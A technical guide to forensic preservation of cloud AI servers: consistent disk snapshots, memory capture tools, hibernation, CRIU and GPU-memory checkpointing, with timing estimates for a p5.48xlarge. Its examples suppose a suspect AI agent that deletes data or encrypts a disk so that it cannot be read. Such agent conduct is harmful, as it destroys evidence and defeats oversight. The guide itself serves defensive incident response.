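Application-consistent copies need help from the guest. On Google Cloud, for example, a Linux guest runs one script before the snapshot and another afterwards. An intruder who controls the guest may have altered those scripts. Writing out the pending data also changes the disk and may overwrite deleted files, but that data could include the last lines of an agent's transcript. A responder who wants both the deleted files and the pending data can take a crash-consistent snapshot first, then have the guest write out its data and take another. Google allows six standard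 snapshots of a disk per hour, which is enough for this.

AWS's advice for ordinary backups conflicts with preserving memory. It recommends pausing writes or unmounting a disk before the snapshot, and stopping the instance before copying its boot disk. Stopping the instance would erase main memory and the local disks. AWS also advises against snapshots of disks on machines that are hibernated or set up for hibernation, but a responder who used hibernation to save a smaller machine's memory needs to copy the boot disk, because it holds the memory file.

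### Several disks at once

A file system on a RAID array can store pieces of one file on different disks, so snapshots taken a few seconds apart may be inconsistent with each other. AWS's *Taking crash-consistent snapshots across multiple Amazon EBS volumes* describes how customers once had to pause writes or stop the instance to avoid this. Amazon now has a command that captures all of an instance's network disks at the same moment, holding up writes for between a few milliseconds and a few seconds.

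The command includes the boot disk unless the customer excludes it. If any disk's snapshot fails, Amazon marks the whole set as failed, according to AWS's *Create multi-volume EBS snapshots from an EC2 instance*. The responder should therefore check the result before anyone changes the original disks. A set that stays at 99% may still be in progress, because Amazon holds every snapshot there until the last one is ready.

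On Google Cloud, the customer puts the disks in a "consistency group" and takes instant snapshots of the whole group, all with the same timestamp. The customer then needs to make a standard snapshot from each instant snapshot, for the reason given above.

Microsoft's equivalent is a restore point, which stores the machine's configuration and a snapshot of each managed disk. Restore points are application-consistent by default, so a responder who doesn't trust the guest has to request crash consistency. Microsoft can't guarantee crash consistency for disks with read/write caching on the host, or for certain newer Intel and AMD machines with more than one data disk. It doesn't support multi-disk crash-consistent restore points on machines whose disks use NVMe controllers. In these cases the responder can take a separate snapshot of each disk and record the time of each request.

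All these methods cover the disks of one instance. If a training job runs on several servers, their snapshots will capture slightly different moments unless the responder can pause the job on all of them.

### What can go wrong when copying a disk in use

An ordinary copying program reads a disk from beginning to end while other programs continue to change it, so the copy can mix data from different times. *Defining Atomicity (and Integrity) for Snapshots of Storage in Forensic Computing* (Ottmann, Breitinger and Freiling, 2025) sets out precisely how such a copy can differ from anything the disk ever contained. Its definitions apply to both memory and disks.

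Consider a disk on which an agent's log is near the beginning and the directory entry for a dataset is near the end:

1. At 10:00 the copying program reads the log.
2. At 10:10 the agent adds a line to the log recording that it is about to delete the dataset.
3. At 10:11 the agent deletes the dataset.
4. At 10:30 the copying program reaches the directory and finds the dataset gone.

The finished copy shows the deletion but not the log line that came before it, so an investigator could wrongly conclude that the agent had concealed what it did. Ottmann and colleagues call such a copy causally inconsistent because it contains an effect without its cause.

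Two unrelated writes can also make the copy show contents that the disk never held at the same time. If one program changes the beginning of the disk after the copying program has read it, and another then changes the end before the copying program reads that, the copy combines the old beginning with the new end. This happens even though the copy doesn't show any effect without its cause.

To describe a copy without this fault, let *m(r, t)* be the true contents of block *r* at time *t*, and *s(r)* the contents of that block in the copy. Ottmann and colleagues define three properties that matter here:

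- **Instantaneous consistency:** the copying program read every block at exactly the same time. This usually requires freezing the machine.
- **Quasi-instantaneous consistency:** the copy could have come from an instantaneous one. In other words, there is a single time *t* for which *s(r) = m(r, t)* for every block.
- **Permissive integrity:** the copy matches the disk at a particular time τ chosen in advance, so *s(r) = m(r, τ)* for every block copied after τ.

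They prove that permissive integrity implies quasi-instantaneous consistency, because τ can serve as the single time *t*. Copy-on-write achieves both properties without freezing the machine. If a provider's snapshot works as documented, τ is the moment the snapshot captures. In the example, the 10:00 copy would then contain the old log and the dataset.

The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often ordinary disk copies go wrong. It argues that investigators should choose the more consistent method where they can, because doubts about how they collected evidence can reduce its value in court. Its authors know of no published research on how likely an inconsistent memory copy is to suggest incriminating evidence that never existed.

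### Copying local disks from inside the guest

According to AWS's *Data persistence for Amazon EC2 instance store volumes*, a customer can't move a local disk to another instance, and an image of a machine that boots from a network disk doesn't include the machine's local disks. Microsoft says its restore points also omit the data on temporary disks.

Once an instance stops, Amazon can't recover the data on its local NVMe disks, the type in the p5.48xlarge, even by removing the physical drives. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* explains that a hardware module encrypts each disk with its own key and destroys that key when the instance stops. The key never leaves the module, and AWS staff can't access it.

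Amazon can also cause this loss by retiring the hardware or automatically recovering the instance on another host. The responder should check for scheduled events and turn off automatic recovery before starting a long copy. After a power failure and restart, the local disks still hold their data, but main memory does not.

A responder can copy a local disk from inside the guest in two ways. A file-level copy takes selected files and folders. It is faster and can start with the most important material, but it misses deleted files and relies on the guest's list of files, which a rootkit may have altered. A block-level copy reads the whole device, including free space. It can recover more data, but it takes just as long when the disk is almost empty. A compromised operating system can falsify either kind of copy.

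Both kinds can mix data from different times, so it helps to stop programs from writing during the copy. On Linux, the `fsfreeze` command writes out cached data and then blocks further changes to a file system. Programs that try to write to it will hang, which an intruder may notice. If the customer set up the disks with Linux's volume manager and left free space, the responder can take a copy-on-write snapshot inside the guest instead. AI servers often combine their local disks into one RAID volume. If so, the responder should copy the combined volume, or copy all the disks and record how they were combined.

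The simplest destination for the copy is a new, empty network disk that the responder attaches through the control plane. Traffic to network disks doesn't pass through security groups, so this works even when the instance is fully isolated. The copy should not go onto the suspect machine's existing disks, because it would overwrite free space. Anyone who controls the guest can alter the copy while the new disk is attached, so the responder should snapshot the new disk as soon as copying finishes and then detach it.

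### How long the copy takes

The minimum copying time is the amount of data divided by the rate. By the figures in AWS's *Accelerated computing Amazon EC2 instance types*, the p5.48xlarge's local disks hold 30.72 TB in all. Its 80-gigabit link to network disks can carry at most 10 gigabytes per second, so a block-level copy of all eight local disks takes at least:

30,720 GB ÷ 10 GB per second = 3,072 seconds, or about 51 minutes

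The table gives the same calculation at lower rates and for a file-level copy of 690 GB of weights, which is about as much as the machine's GPUs can hold.

| Rate | All eight local disks (30.72 TB) | Weight files only (690 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 gigabits per second | 51 minutes | 1 minute 9 seconds |
| 20 gigabits per second | 3 hours 25 minutes | 4 minutes 36 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 6 hours 50 minutes | 9 minutes 12 seconds |
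| 1 gigabit per second | 2 days 20 hours | 1 hour 32 minutes |

A real copy will probably be slower than the top row shows. One network disk usually can't accept data at the link's full speed, so the responder would need to write to several in parallel to reach that speed. The suspect workload may also be using the link, and many small files slow a file-level copy.

The minimum copy time isn't much shorter on newer machines. The p6-b300.48xlarge has the same local disk capacity and a 100-gigabit link, which reduces the minimum to 41 minutes. The smaller p5.4xlarge has one-eighth of the p5.48xlarge's local storage and one-eighth of its link speed, so its minimum is also 51 minutes.

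If there isn't time to copy everything, the responder can begin with transcripts, logs and any weights that have no copy elsewhere. Once those files are on a network disk, stopping the instance won't erase them.

### Disks encrypted with the provider's keys

Whether investigators can read the copy of an encrypted disk depends largely on whether the provider's storage system or the guest encrypts it.

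When Amazon's storage system encrypts a disk, the key is in the Key Management Service (KMS), and the guest sees an ordinary disk. A snapshot uses the same key as its source. To read the snapshot from a forensic account, the customer has to share it with that account and give the account permission to use the key. Amazon doesn't allow customers to share snapshots encrypted with its default key, so they first have to make a copy under a key they manage.

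Making another copy under a key that belongs to the forensic account is sensible, because otherwise anyone who can disable or delete the original key can make the evidence unreadable. Changing keys requires a full copy instead of an incremental one, which takes more time and storage. AWS offers a ready-made forensic workflow that takes the snapshot and shares it with the forensic account, but the customer should test key permissions before an incident.

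Google Cloud customers can manage a key in Google's key service or supply one directly. To make a disk from an instant snapshot protected by a customer-managed key, the responder has to provide that key. Using a snapshot encrypted with a customer-supplied key requires the same key, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*. Google doesn't keep customer-supplied keys, so it may be unable to read a snapshot it holds if the customer is absent or hostile.

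An attacker can also use permission to read snapshots to steal data. Google warns that anyone with this permission can restore a snapshot in a project they control, even in another organisation. The attacker could then copy everything on the disk, including any model weights, without connecting to the quarantined instance.

Microsoft's restore points don't keep the source disk's encryption settings. If the customer copies a restore point to another region, Microsoft replaces a customer-managed key with one of its own. The evidence stays encrypted, but the customer no longer controls the key, so the responder should record which key protects each copy.

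### Disks encrypted inside the guest

The guest can also encrypt a disk itself, with software such as LUKS on Linux or BitLocker on Windows. The provider's storage system then receives only encrypted data, so the snapshot contains data that the provider's keys can't decrypt.

While the disk is unlocked, the guest keeps the key in main memory. The customer may have another copy, such as a recovery key or a passphrase. Azure Disk Encryption, for example, works inside the guest and stores its keys in the customer's key vault. But if an intruder or an AI agent encrypted the disk with a key that exists only in memory, stopping the machine would make the disk permanently unreadable. Some confidential VMs, whose memory the processor encrypts, receive their disk key only after passing a hardware check at startup.

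Before anyone stops the original machine, a responder should test the snapshot by making a new disk from it and checking that the files open. If they don't, the responder can copy the files from inside the guest while the original disk is still unlocked, or capture main memory and try to recover the disk's encryption key from it.

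## Capturing main memory

A responder can copy main memory by running a tool inside the guest, having the provider dump it through the hypervisor, hibernating the machine, or checkpointing one container or process. On a large GPU server such as Amazon's p5.48xlarge, a customer who needs all 2,048 GiB of main memory has to run a tool inside the guest. Amazon doesn't hibernate that kind of machine, and it designed its servers so that its own staff can't read a guest's memory.

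| Route | Who can use it | What it needs beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool inside the guest | Anyone with administrator rights in the guest | A tool that works on the guest's kernel | The guest keeps running and can mislead the tool |
| Hypervisor dump | The provider | A hypervisor that can read guest memory | The large providers don't offer it to customers |
| Hibernation or suspension | The customer, through the control plane | A supported machine and, on Amazon, a setting made at launch | Small machines only, and the guest has to cooperate |
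| Checkpoint with CRIU | Whoever administers the system that runs the container | CRIU and a kernel that supports it | Covers only the chosen processes |

### Tools inside the guest

The usual free tools for Linux are AVML and LiME. Both need administrator rights, and they differ mainly in how they access memory that belongs to other programs.

AVML, from Microsoft, is an ordinary program that reads memory through special files provided by the kernel (the core of the operating system), such as `/proc/kcore`. The responder copies a single file to the machine and runs it, without compiling anything or knowing the Linux version in advance. According to Docs.rs' *avml 0.18.0*, AVML tries three of these files in turn until one works. It runs only on x86-64 processors, so it can run on the p5.48xlarge but not on Amazon's P6e-GB200 systems, which have Arm processors.

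LiME is a module that loads into the Linux kernel, so someone has to compile it for the exact kernel the guest is running, preferably before an emergency. *Automate incident response and forensics*, by Kauffman and Jakubowski, describes an Amazon workflow that builds LiME modules in advance for each of a customer's machine images. A responder starts the workflow by tagging the instance. The workflow copies the memory and disks through Systems Manager, Amazon's remote management service, and then isolates the instance. It supports only Linux on x86 processors. If the guest lacks Amazon's command-line tool, the scripts try to download it from the internet, which will fail if the instance is already in quarantine, so customers who plan to use the workflow should include the tool in their images.

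Two of LiME's settings can spoil a capture. By default, LiME skips a region of memory if a single page (4 KiB) takes more than a second to read, according to GitHub's *LiME ~ Linux Memory Extractor*. Setting `timeout=0` prevents this. The `raw` format joins the regions without recording where each one came from, so most analysis software can't use the file. The `lime` format records each region's position.

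Security settings in the guest can block both tools. Many Linux distributions turn on kernel lockdown when the machine starts with Secure Boot, which checks the signatures of startup software. In its "integrity" mode, lockdown refuses kernel modules that lack a trusted signature, so an ordinary build of LiME won't load. According to Docs.rs, AVML can't capture memory under lockdown either. Turning lockdown off or adding a new signing key requires a reboot, which erases the memory. A responder can check the active mode by reading `/sys/kernel/security/lockdown`.

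*LEMON* (Oliveri, Cavenati and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name for these machines. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they can't crash it. These programs don't need a signature, so LEMON works under lockdown's integrity mode. Lockdown's stricter confidentiality mode would block it, but no major distribution turns that mode on by default. LEMON runs on x86-64 and Arm processors with Linux 5.5 or later. The largest machine in the published tests had 32 GB of memory, so a customer whose servers have terabytes of memory should test LEMON on one of them before relying on it.

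The responder also has to get the memory file off the quarantined machine. LiME can send memory to whoever connects to it. With `localhostonly=1` it accepts connections only from the guest itself, and the responder can forward the data through the login session that the quarantine already permits, which encrypts the transfer and avoids opening another port. AVML can upload to a pre-signed address, a temporary web link that allows a limited operation such as creating one file. The responder generates the link on a clean machine, so no storage credentials go onto the suspect one.

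Oliveri and colleagues found that AVML saved the whole memory image to the guest's disk before uploading it, but LinuxLinks lists direct streaming to remote storage among AVML's features. The installed version is worth checking, because an unexpected two-terabyte file could fill the guest's disk and overwrite deleted data.

On Azure, a customer can also run AVML through a VM extension, a program that an agent in the guest runs on instruction from the control plane. The customer doesn't have to log in, but the capture still depends on the guest.

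### How the tool and the guest affect the evidence

A capture tool uses some of the memory it is copying. Logging in starts new processes, loading the tool takes up free pages, and saving the output fills the kernel's file cache. Free pages matter because they often hold data from programs that have ended. On a test phone, Oliveri and colleagues recovered contact details from the memory of a password manager that was no longer running. The details were not in the phone's storage or logs.

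The tool also depends on the guest's kernel to read memory and report it accurately. An attacker who controls the kernel can interfere with the tool, give it false data or clear parts of memory before it reads them. *UEFI Memory Forensics* (Segal, Cochavi Gorelik et al., 2025) concludes that no purely software-based method can guarantee a reliable capture from a compromised system, but still describes memory analysis as one of the most effective methods available, especially when investigators compare its results with disks, network records and logs. For a cloud instance, the best comparison is with evidence recorded outside the guest. If flow logs show steady traffic to an address that doesn't appear among the connections in memory, the capture may be incomplete or tampered with.

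The responder can reduce the disturbance by preparing the tool, its settings and the destination before logging in, then running as few commands as possible. Recording each command and when it ran helps the investigator separate the responder's traces from the suspect's.

### Dumps by the hypervisor

A hypervisor can pause a guest and write its memory to a file without running anything inside the guest. Fellicious, Reiser and Granitzer (2025) explain in *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* that hypervisors can inspect a guest's processors, memory and devices, while software in the guest can't alter the hypervisor. A rootkit that hides things from the guest's own tools therefore can't change what the hypervisor reads. The open-source hypervisor QEMU/KVM has a command for writing a guest's memory to a file. A smaller provider or a company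 with a private cloud may be able to use it on a suspect guest without the guest's password.

AWS says that no system or person can access an instance's memory on its Nitro servers, the hardware behind its current instances, and that even its most privileged staff can't bypass this restriction. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* gives customers the same assurance. Amazon therefore can't make a memory dump, either at a customer's request or when the customer is hostile, so only someone with access to the guest can copy its memory.

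Microsoft and Google don't offer customers a hypervisor dump either. A customer who might need one should ask in advance whether the provider's staff could make it, under what authority, and how quickly.

Segal and colleagues point out that some virtualisation products notify software in the guest before the hypervisor takes a snapshot, which gives malware a chance to remove its traces. The operator should turn off these notifications. On a GPU server, pausing the guest's processors may not stop the GPUs, which can continue writing results into main memory. The operator has to pause the GPUs too or accept that some pages may change during the dump.

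### Hibernation and suspension

Amazon and Microsoft rely on the guest to save its own memory, a process that AWS's *Hibernate your Amazon EC2 instance* calls suspend-to-disk. Google signals the guest to sleep and then saves the memory itself. If the guest doesn't respond within three minutes, Google abandons the suspension, so an intruder who controls the operating system can block the suspension.

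The example machine has too much memory to hibernate, and many smaller machines can't hibernate because they weren't set up for it in advance. AWS doesn't let customers enable hibernation on an existing instance, whether it is running or stopped. Microsoft does, but *Hibernating Linux virtual machines*, from the documentation for its China cloud, tells customers to deallocate the machine first. Deallocating erases the memory a responder would want to save.

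| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the customer can enable it | At launch only | At creation, or later after deallocating the machine | No setting for most guests; Windows and Debian 8 or 9 need configuration |
| Largest memory | Under 150 GiB on Linux, 16 GiB on Windows | 64 GB, or 112 GB on certain GPU series | 208 GB |
| Not available for | Bare-metal and GPU instances | Most GPU series; Linux guests with Trusted Launch | Bare metal, confidential VMs, any instance with GPUs or TPUs |
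| Where the memory goes | Encrypted boot disk | Operating system disk | Storage that Google manages |

Trusted Launch, in the table, is Microsoft's set of startup protections, which includes Secure Boot. TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

Where the provider stores the memory determines what an investigator can do with it. On Amazon and Microsoft, the saved memory is on the boot disk, and the responder should copy that disk before anyone resumes the machine, because the guest may then reuse that space. The operating system saves memory in its own hibernation format rather than as a plain copy, so the investigator needs software that can read that format. Linux may also have discarded cached file contents to make the saved file smaller.

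Google's documentation describes resuming a suspended instance from its saved memory but not downloading that memory as a file. Suspending an instance can preserve its memory for up to 60 days while a team prepares. To examine the memory, the team has to resume the instance and run a capture tool inside it. Resuming also restarts whatever the suspension stopped, so the network quarantine should be in place first.

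Segal and colleagues add that Windows notifies running programs before it hibernates, so malware can erase data first. Hibernation is most useful when the machine is small, its administrator has lost the password, and nobody seems to have tampered with the kernel.

### Checkpointing one container or process

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) is a Linux tool that freezes a group of processes and writes their memory, open files and other state to disk. It is useful when an AI agent runs in a container, an isolated group of processes that shares the machine's kernel with others. The agent may use a few gigabytes of memory on a server with two terabytes, so the checkpoint can finish long before a capture of the server's full memory would.

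Running CRIU requires administrator rights on the system that hosts the container, but no support from the software inside the container. Container software such as Podman can call CRIU directly. Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, has a checkpoint function that its developers designed with forensic analysis in mind, but it works only if the cluster's container software supports it. Customers who rent containers without access to the underlying machine usually can't use it.

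CRIU normally kills the processes after saving them. The option `--leave-stopped` keeps them frozen instead, and `--leave-running` lets them continue. To save open network connections, the responder has to use `--tcp-established`. Processes that use a GPU need additional support from the GPU's driver.

A checkpoint can preserve an agent's recent transcript and loaded credentials, but it doesn't contain the kernel's memory or any process outside the chosen group, so it can't reveal a rootkit or a second program that the agent started elsewhere on the machine. CRIU also places a small piece of its own code in each process while it copies the memory, and like AVML, it relies on the machine's kernel. If there is time, the responder can make the checkpoint first and then capture all of memory.

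### Why a capture from a running system mixes different moments

AVML and LiME copy memory one page at a time, in order of physical address, so a capture from a running guest can mix data from different moments, just as an ordinary disk copy can.

Suppose a capture of the p5.48xlarge starts at 10:00 and takes a little over an hour. At 10:05 the tool copies the list of an agent's open connections. One entry points to a record that is stored much later in memory and describes a connection to 198.51.100.7. At 10:20 the agent closes that connection, and the kernel reuses the record for a monitoring program's connection to a different address. The tool doesn't copy the record until 10:50, so in the finished file the agent appears to be connected to the monitoring program's server, and the real destination is missing.

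Oliveri and Balzarotti (2025), in *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps*, were the first to count such faults precisely. They used PANDA, which records a virtual machine's execution and can replay it exactly. During each replay, they tracked the kernel's writes, noted when the capture tool copied each page, and checked whether records that pointed to one another still matched.

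The main experiment used an Ubuntu desktop with 4 GiB of memory, running a browser, an email program and office software. In each of ten runs, the desktop sat idle for 30 minutes before LiME captured its memory. Most captures took several minutes, and the slowest took 17.

All ten captures contained faults in the page tables, which record where each process's memory is stored, with between 3 and 569 faults per capture. In six captures, the faults affected the kernel's own page tables. Across 17 types of kernel record that analysis software uses, each capture had between roughly 2,000 and more than 20,000 faults. About 23% of the records that describe processes had at least one fault.

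Some of these faults could change the outcome of an investigation. In one capture, memory from the graphical login program appeared to belong to LibreOffice and Thunderbird, and an investigator could mistake it for injected code. A fault in another field could make a process seem to have had fewer privileges than it did. Of the 33 analysis functions examined in Volatility 2, an older version of the standard memory analysis program, 32 relied on at least one affected field. The exception searches all of memory for process records instead of following links from one record to the next.

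An investigator may detect a link that leads to the wrong kind of data. A link to a valid-looking record whose contents have changed, as in the example above, is much harder to notice because nothing in the file reveals the substitution. Oliveri and Balzarotti accept that most of the faults may be irrelevant to an investigation, and they counted errors in the data, not investigators' wrong conclusions. They also regard their counts as a lower bound. PANDA emulated only one processor core, and the machine was idle with three-quarters of its memory free. The p5.48xlarge has 192 virtual processors and 512 times as much memory.

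A memory capture is more accurate when sent over the network than when saved to disk. In a test with 1 GiB of memory, saving the capture to disk in the ordinary way caused the kernel to write to about 249,000 of 262,144 pages, while sending it over the network affected fewer than 500. Oliveri and colleagues later compared live captures with a copy made while the guest was paused. On a minimal machine with 8 GB of memory, about 230 MB differed when the tool saved to disk and less than 10 MB when it used the network, although the network capture took several times as long. On a desktop system, both differences were around ten times larger.

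AVML disturbs memory more than LiME because it has to pass each page from the kernel to an ordinary program and back. Oliveri and Balzarotti measured 68 GiB of kernel writes when capturing the 4 GiB machine with AVML, and 38 GiB with LiME. They recommend a kernel module that sends memory over the network. The more recent comparison found that AVML, LiME and LEMON gave similar results when saving to disk, so a responder without a matching LiME module loses little by using AVML.

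### Why freezing the guest solves the problem

If the hypervisor stops all of the guest's processors, no program or kernel routine can change memory during the copy. In the terms used for disks, the copy has instantaneous consistency. In the example, the agent's connection list and the connection record would both date from 10:00, however long the copying took.

Customers of the large providers can't freeze the guest, but they can pause the suspect programs inside it. On Linux, the command `kill -STOP` suspends a process, which can't block or ignore the signal, and the container equivalent suspends a whole group of processes. The kernel and other programs continue to run, so some faults remain, but the suspect processes can no longer change their own memory or open and close connections, which are probably the most important records. This works only if the guest's kernel carries out the command,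 and another program may detect that the process has stopped.

### How long the capture takes and how much space it needs

The example machine's 2,048 GiB of memory is about 2,199 GB. At its maximum disk speed of 80 gigabits (10 gigabytes) per second, the minimum time is:

2,199 GB ÷ 10 GB per second = 220 seconds, or 3 minutes 40 seconds

| Rate | p5.48xlarge (2,048 GiB) | Machine with 128 GiB |
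|---|---|---|
| 80 gigabits per second | 3 minutes 40 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 20 gigabits per second | 14 minutes 40 seconds | 55 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 29 minutes | 1 minute 50 seconds |
| 4 gigabits per second | 1 hour 13 minutes | 4 minutes 35 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4 hours 53 minutes | 18 minutes |

Until a customer has measured the speed on its own servers, an hour or more is a safer estimate for this machine than the top row. In timing tests by Oliveri and colleagues, all three tools could use the full speed of a 4-gigabit disk, and LiME and LEMON could do the same with a 1-gigabit network connection. The tests didn't cover faster hardware, and a tool that copies memory in one continuous stream may not keep up with an 80-gigabit link.

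Newer hardware raises the theoretical limit on capture speed. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine release notes* describe C4N machines with up to 1,488 GB of memory and disk bandwidth of up to 25 GiB per second. At that rate, writing all 1,488 GB to disk would take at least about one minute.

An uncompressed memory capture is slightly larger than the memory itself, so the p5.48xlarge needs a destination disk of more than 2,048 GiB. A new 2,500 GiB network disk leaves some room for the file system. As with copies of local disks, the responder may have to write to several network disks in parallel and should avoid writing to the machine's existing disks.

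Compression saves space and can save time on a slow link. GitHub reports that LiME's compression can make a capture up to four times faster. At that rate, the transfer at 1 gigabit per second would take about 1 hour 13 minutes instead of nearly five hours. Empty memory compresses well, but model weights and encrypted data hardly compress at all, and an AI server may keep a lot of both in main memory. Compression also takes processor time in the guest, so it could slow the capture on a fast link.

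### What analysis can recover

A memory file is a series of bytes with no index. Volatility 3, a free analysis program, turns it into lists of processes, connections and other records. Volatility 3 needs a symbol file that describes where the kernel keeps each kind of record and how it is laid out. The symbol file has to match the guest's kernel exactly, because even a routine security update can move the data.

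The investigator can usually build the symbol file for a common Linux distribution from the kernel's published debugging information, but this may not exist for a custom kernel. Oliveri and colleagues adapted btf2json to build the file from two sources on the running machine, `/sys/kernel/btf/vmlinux` and `/proc/kallsyms`. Both are small, so a responder should save them with the capture. If the guest's kernel may be returning false data, collecting them from a clean machine started from the same image is safer. The investigator then has to account for the random offset that Linux adds to kernel addresses at each boot.

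Volatility can list processes by following the kernel's list or by searching all of memory for anything that looks like a process record. The search can find processes that have ended or that a rootkit has removed from the list. A process that appears only in the search results is worth investigating, but it may have started or ended during the capture.

Connection records show the addresses and ports each process was using. On a quarantined machine, they may include connections that the network rules have blocked but the guest still lists as open. These can identify the servers an agent was using before isolation. Flow logs can confirm those addresses and show how much data moved, while memory can identify the program responsible.

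Volatility can recover the command history that Bash keeps in memory, including commands that the user has deleted from the history file or not yet saved to disk. This works less well for AI agents because they typically start a new shell for each command, and a shell used this way keeps no history. The investigator should search the agent's process memory for the text of its transcript and check the arguments of any programs that were still running. A plain text search works even without a symbol file, although longer passages may be split up because neighbouring pages of a process can be far apart in physical memory.

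Memory can also contain keys that decrypt other evidence. SSH, the usual protocol for remote logins on Linux, encrypts each session with temporary keys that both computers hold in memory. Fellicious and colleagues describe several ways to find these keys. One of them, an earlier method of Fellicious's, identified 99.6% of the memory segments containing keys in a test dataset. If the customer recorded the network packets, an investigator can use the keys to decrypt an intruder's session and read the commands. The investigator has to capture memory while it still contains the keys, which usually means before the session ends.

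Software can find many disk encryption keys without a symbol file, because the widely used AES cipher expands each key into a longer sequence with a recognisable mathematical structure. The investigator can try each candidate on a copy of the encrypted disk. If one works, the snapshot can be read without the passphrase. It is best to test the keys before stopping the instance, while it may still be possible to recapture the memory.

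## Preserving model weights, accelerator memory and model logs

Copying an AI server's disks and main memory may not capture the weights the model was using, because those are in accelerator memory. This matters little for most finished models, since the same weights are also on disk. But if a model is still being trained, or someone has deleted its files, its current weights may exist only in GPU memory, which current tools copy reliably only in simple cases.

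### Where the parts of a running model are

Serving software, which runs a model and answers requests, starts by reading the weight files into GPU memory. In *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026), Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues divide what the software then holds into the weights, the runtime (such as prepared GPU programs and communication buffers) and the data for requests in progress. The request data includes the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far so the model doesn't have to reprocess that text for each new word.

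| Part | Usual place | What happens if the serving software exits |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Network disk, local disk or object storage such as S3 | They remain |
| Loaded weights | Accelerator memory | Lost |
| KV cache | Accelerator memory | Lost |
| Text of current requests | Main memory, and sometimes a log | Lost unless logged |
| Past prompts, outputs and tool calls | Log files in the guest, or a logging service outside it | They remain |
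| System prompt and settings | Configuration files, or the command that started the software | Files remain, but the command may be lost |

Weights can also be in main memory, because Linux keeps recently read files in spare memory. Linux keeps the contents of a deleted weight file as long as a program has the file open, and during that time a responder can copy it through the program's entry in `/proc`.

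Some agents run on the instance but send their prompts to a model hosted elsewhere. In that case, the instance has no model weights to save, and the company that hosts the model may have the best record of the prompts and replies. The responder should ask the company early to preserve that record.

### Why a main-memory capture misses the GPUs

AVML and LiME copy the memory of the server's CPUs. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) explains that a GPU's memory has its own address space, which the CPUs can't read. CRIU needs plug-ins from the GPU makers for the same reason, according to CRIU's *GPU Checkpointing*.

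Some machines that combine an NVIDIA processor and GPU are an exception. *Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM) 1.0*, an NVIDIA paper, describes one mode in which Linux treats GPU memory as additional system memory and another in which it doesn't. A customer with such machines should test in advance whether a capture tool includes GPU memory.

Main memory can still contain the text of recent requests. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes a test in which prompts containing unique codes were sent to a nine-billion-parameter model running partly on a GPU and partly on the main processors. After one request, nine of the sixteen codes were in main memory, and after two more, all sixteen were. A model that runs entirely on GPUs may leave less text there. Serving software may also hold text as token numbers, which represent pieces of words, so an investigator should search for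 both forms.

### Copying accelerator memory

NVIDIA's driver can pause a program and move the contents of its GPU memory into main memory. The command-line tool for this is `cuda-checkpoint`, and CRIU can call it through a plug-in. Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues (2025), in *CRIUgpu*, describe the sequence:

1. The plug-in locks the program's access to the GPU, so that new work waits while current work finishes. If this takes more than 10 seconds, CRIU by default gives up and lets the program continue.
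2. CRIU suspends the program's threads on the main processors.
3. The driver copies the GPU memory into the program's own main memory and releases the GPU.
4. CRIU writes the program's main memory, which now includes the GPU data, to disk.

CUDA checkpointing works only on Linux, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing*. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing CUDA Applications with CRIU* gives 550 as the oldest suitable driver version. The responder needs administrator rights in the guest, so a provider that can't log in can't use it. The machine also needs enough free main memory to hold the GPU data, which could be 640 GiB on the p5.48xlarge.

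A responder should not use `kill -STOP` on the program beforehand. Stoyanov and colleagues found that the lock then hangs until the program resumes.

The third step overwrites free main memory, so it is better to capture main memory first if the traces left there matter. A capture made after the third step will include the GPU data, which is in main memory by then. NVIDIA also lets a program copy the GPU data to other storage without placing it in main memory, but someone has to write that program in advance.

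In *Reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for faster cold starts*, Finn found that a thread inside the target program does the copying, so an attacker who has altered that program might be able to block or falsify the copy. Finn also changed a number in the copy while the program was paused, and the program continued from the new value when it was restored. The responder should write the copy to disk and immediately calculate its hash, a short code that changes if any of the data changes.

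AMD's CRIU plug-in saves GPU memory directly to checkpoint files. Stoyanov and colleagues tested it with small scientific programs on a single GPU, not with language models.

The published timings are for much less data than a full p5.48xlarge holds:

| Test | GPUs | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model | One H100 | 54 GB | 77 seconds |
| The same | One A100 | 54 GB | 2 minutes 26 seconds |
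| Training GPT-2 Small | Four A100s | 41 GB | 55 seconds |
| Idle test program, copied to main memory only | One RTX 4090 | 8.4 GiB | 2.7 seconds |

The last row comes from Finn and the others from Stoyanov and colleagues. At the rate of the H100 test, 640 GiB would take about 16 minutes. More GPUs would probably not speed this up, because Saereesitthipitak and colleagues report that `cuda-checkpoint` copies GPU memory serially. Faster storage might speed it up, since the test servers used hard disks. Finn found that preparing main memory to receive the data took most of the copying time, and that letting Linux use larger memory pages removed most of that delay.

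*GPU Checkpoint/Restore Made Fast and Lightweight* presents a research tool that takes 72% less time than NVIDIA's. However, *Foundry* (2026) lists the tool among systems that record a program's GPU activity during normal operation, so a customer would have to install it before an incident.

### Servers with several GPUs

Large models run on several GPUs that exchange data, and `cuda-checkpoint` doesn't rebuild all the connections between them. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues solved this with a helper library that records the connections, takes them down before the capture and rebuilds them afterwards. The serving software has to load the library at startup, so a responder can't add it to a running program.

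NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers* lists single-GPU capture as supported for vLLM and SGLang, two widely used model-serving programs. It describes capture of several GPUs in one server as "highly experimental" for vLLM and a work in progress for SGLang. Capture across several servers is still in development for both.

These systems are designed to restart a model, which is harder than preserving evidence. `cuda-checkpoint` preserves the contents of GPU memory, so a multi-GPU capture that finishes may contain usable weights even if nobody can restart the program from it. Completing the capture can depend on the hardware. In the NVIDIA forum post *Running cuda-checkpoint on SGLang fails on H200, but succeeds on H100*, a user reported that the same procedure worked on the H100 but failed on the newer H200. A customer should test it on each type of server it rents.

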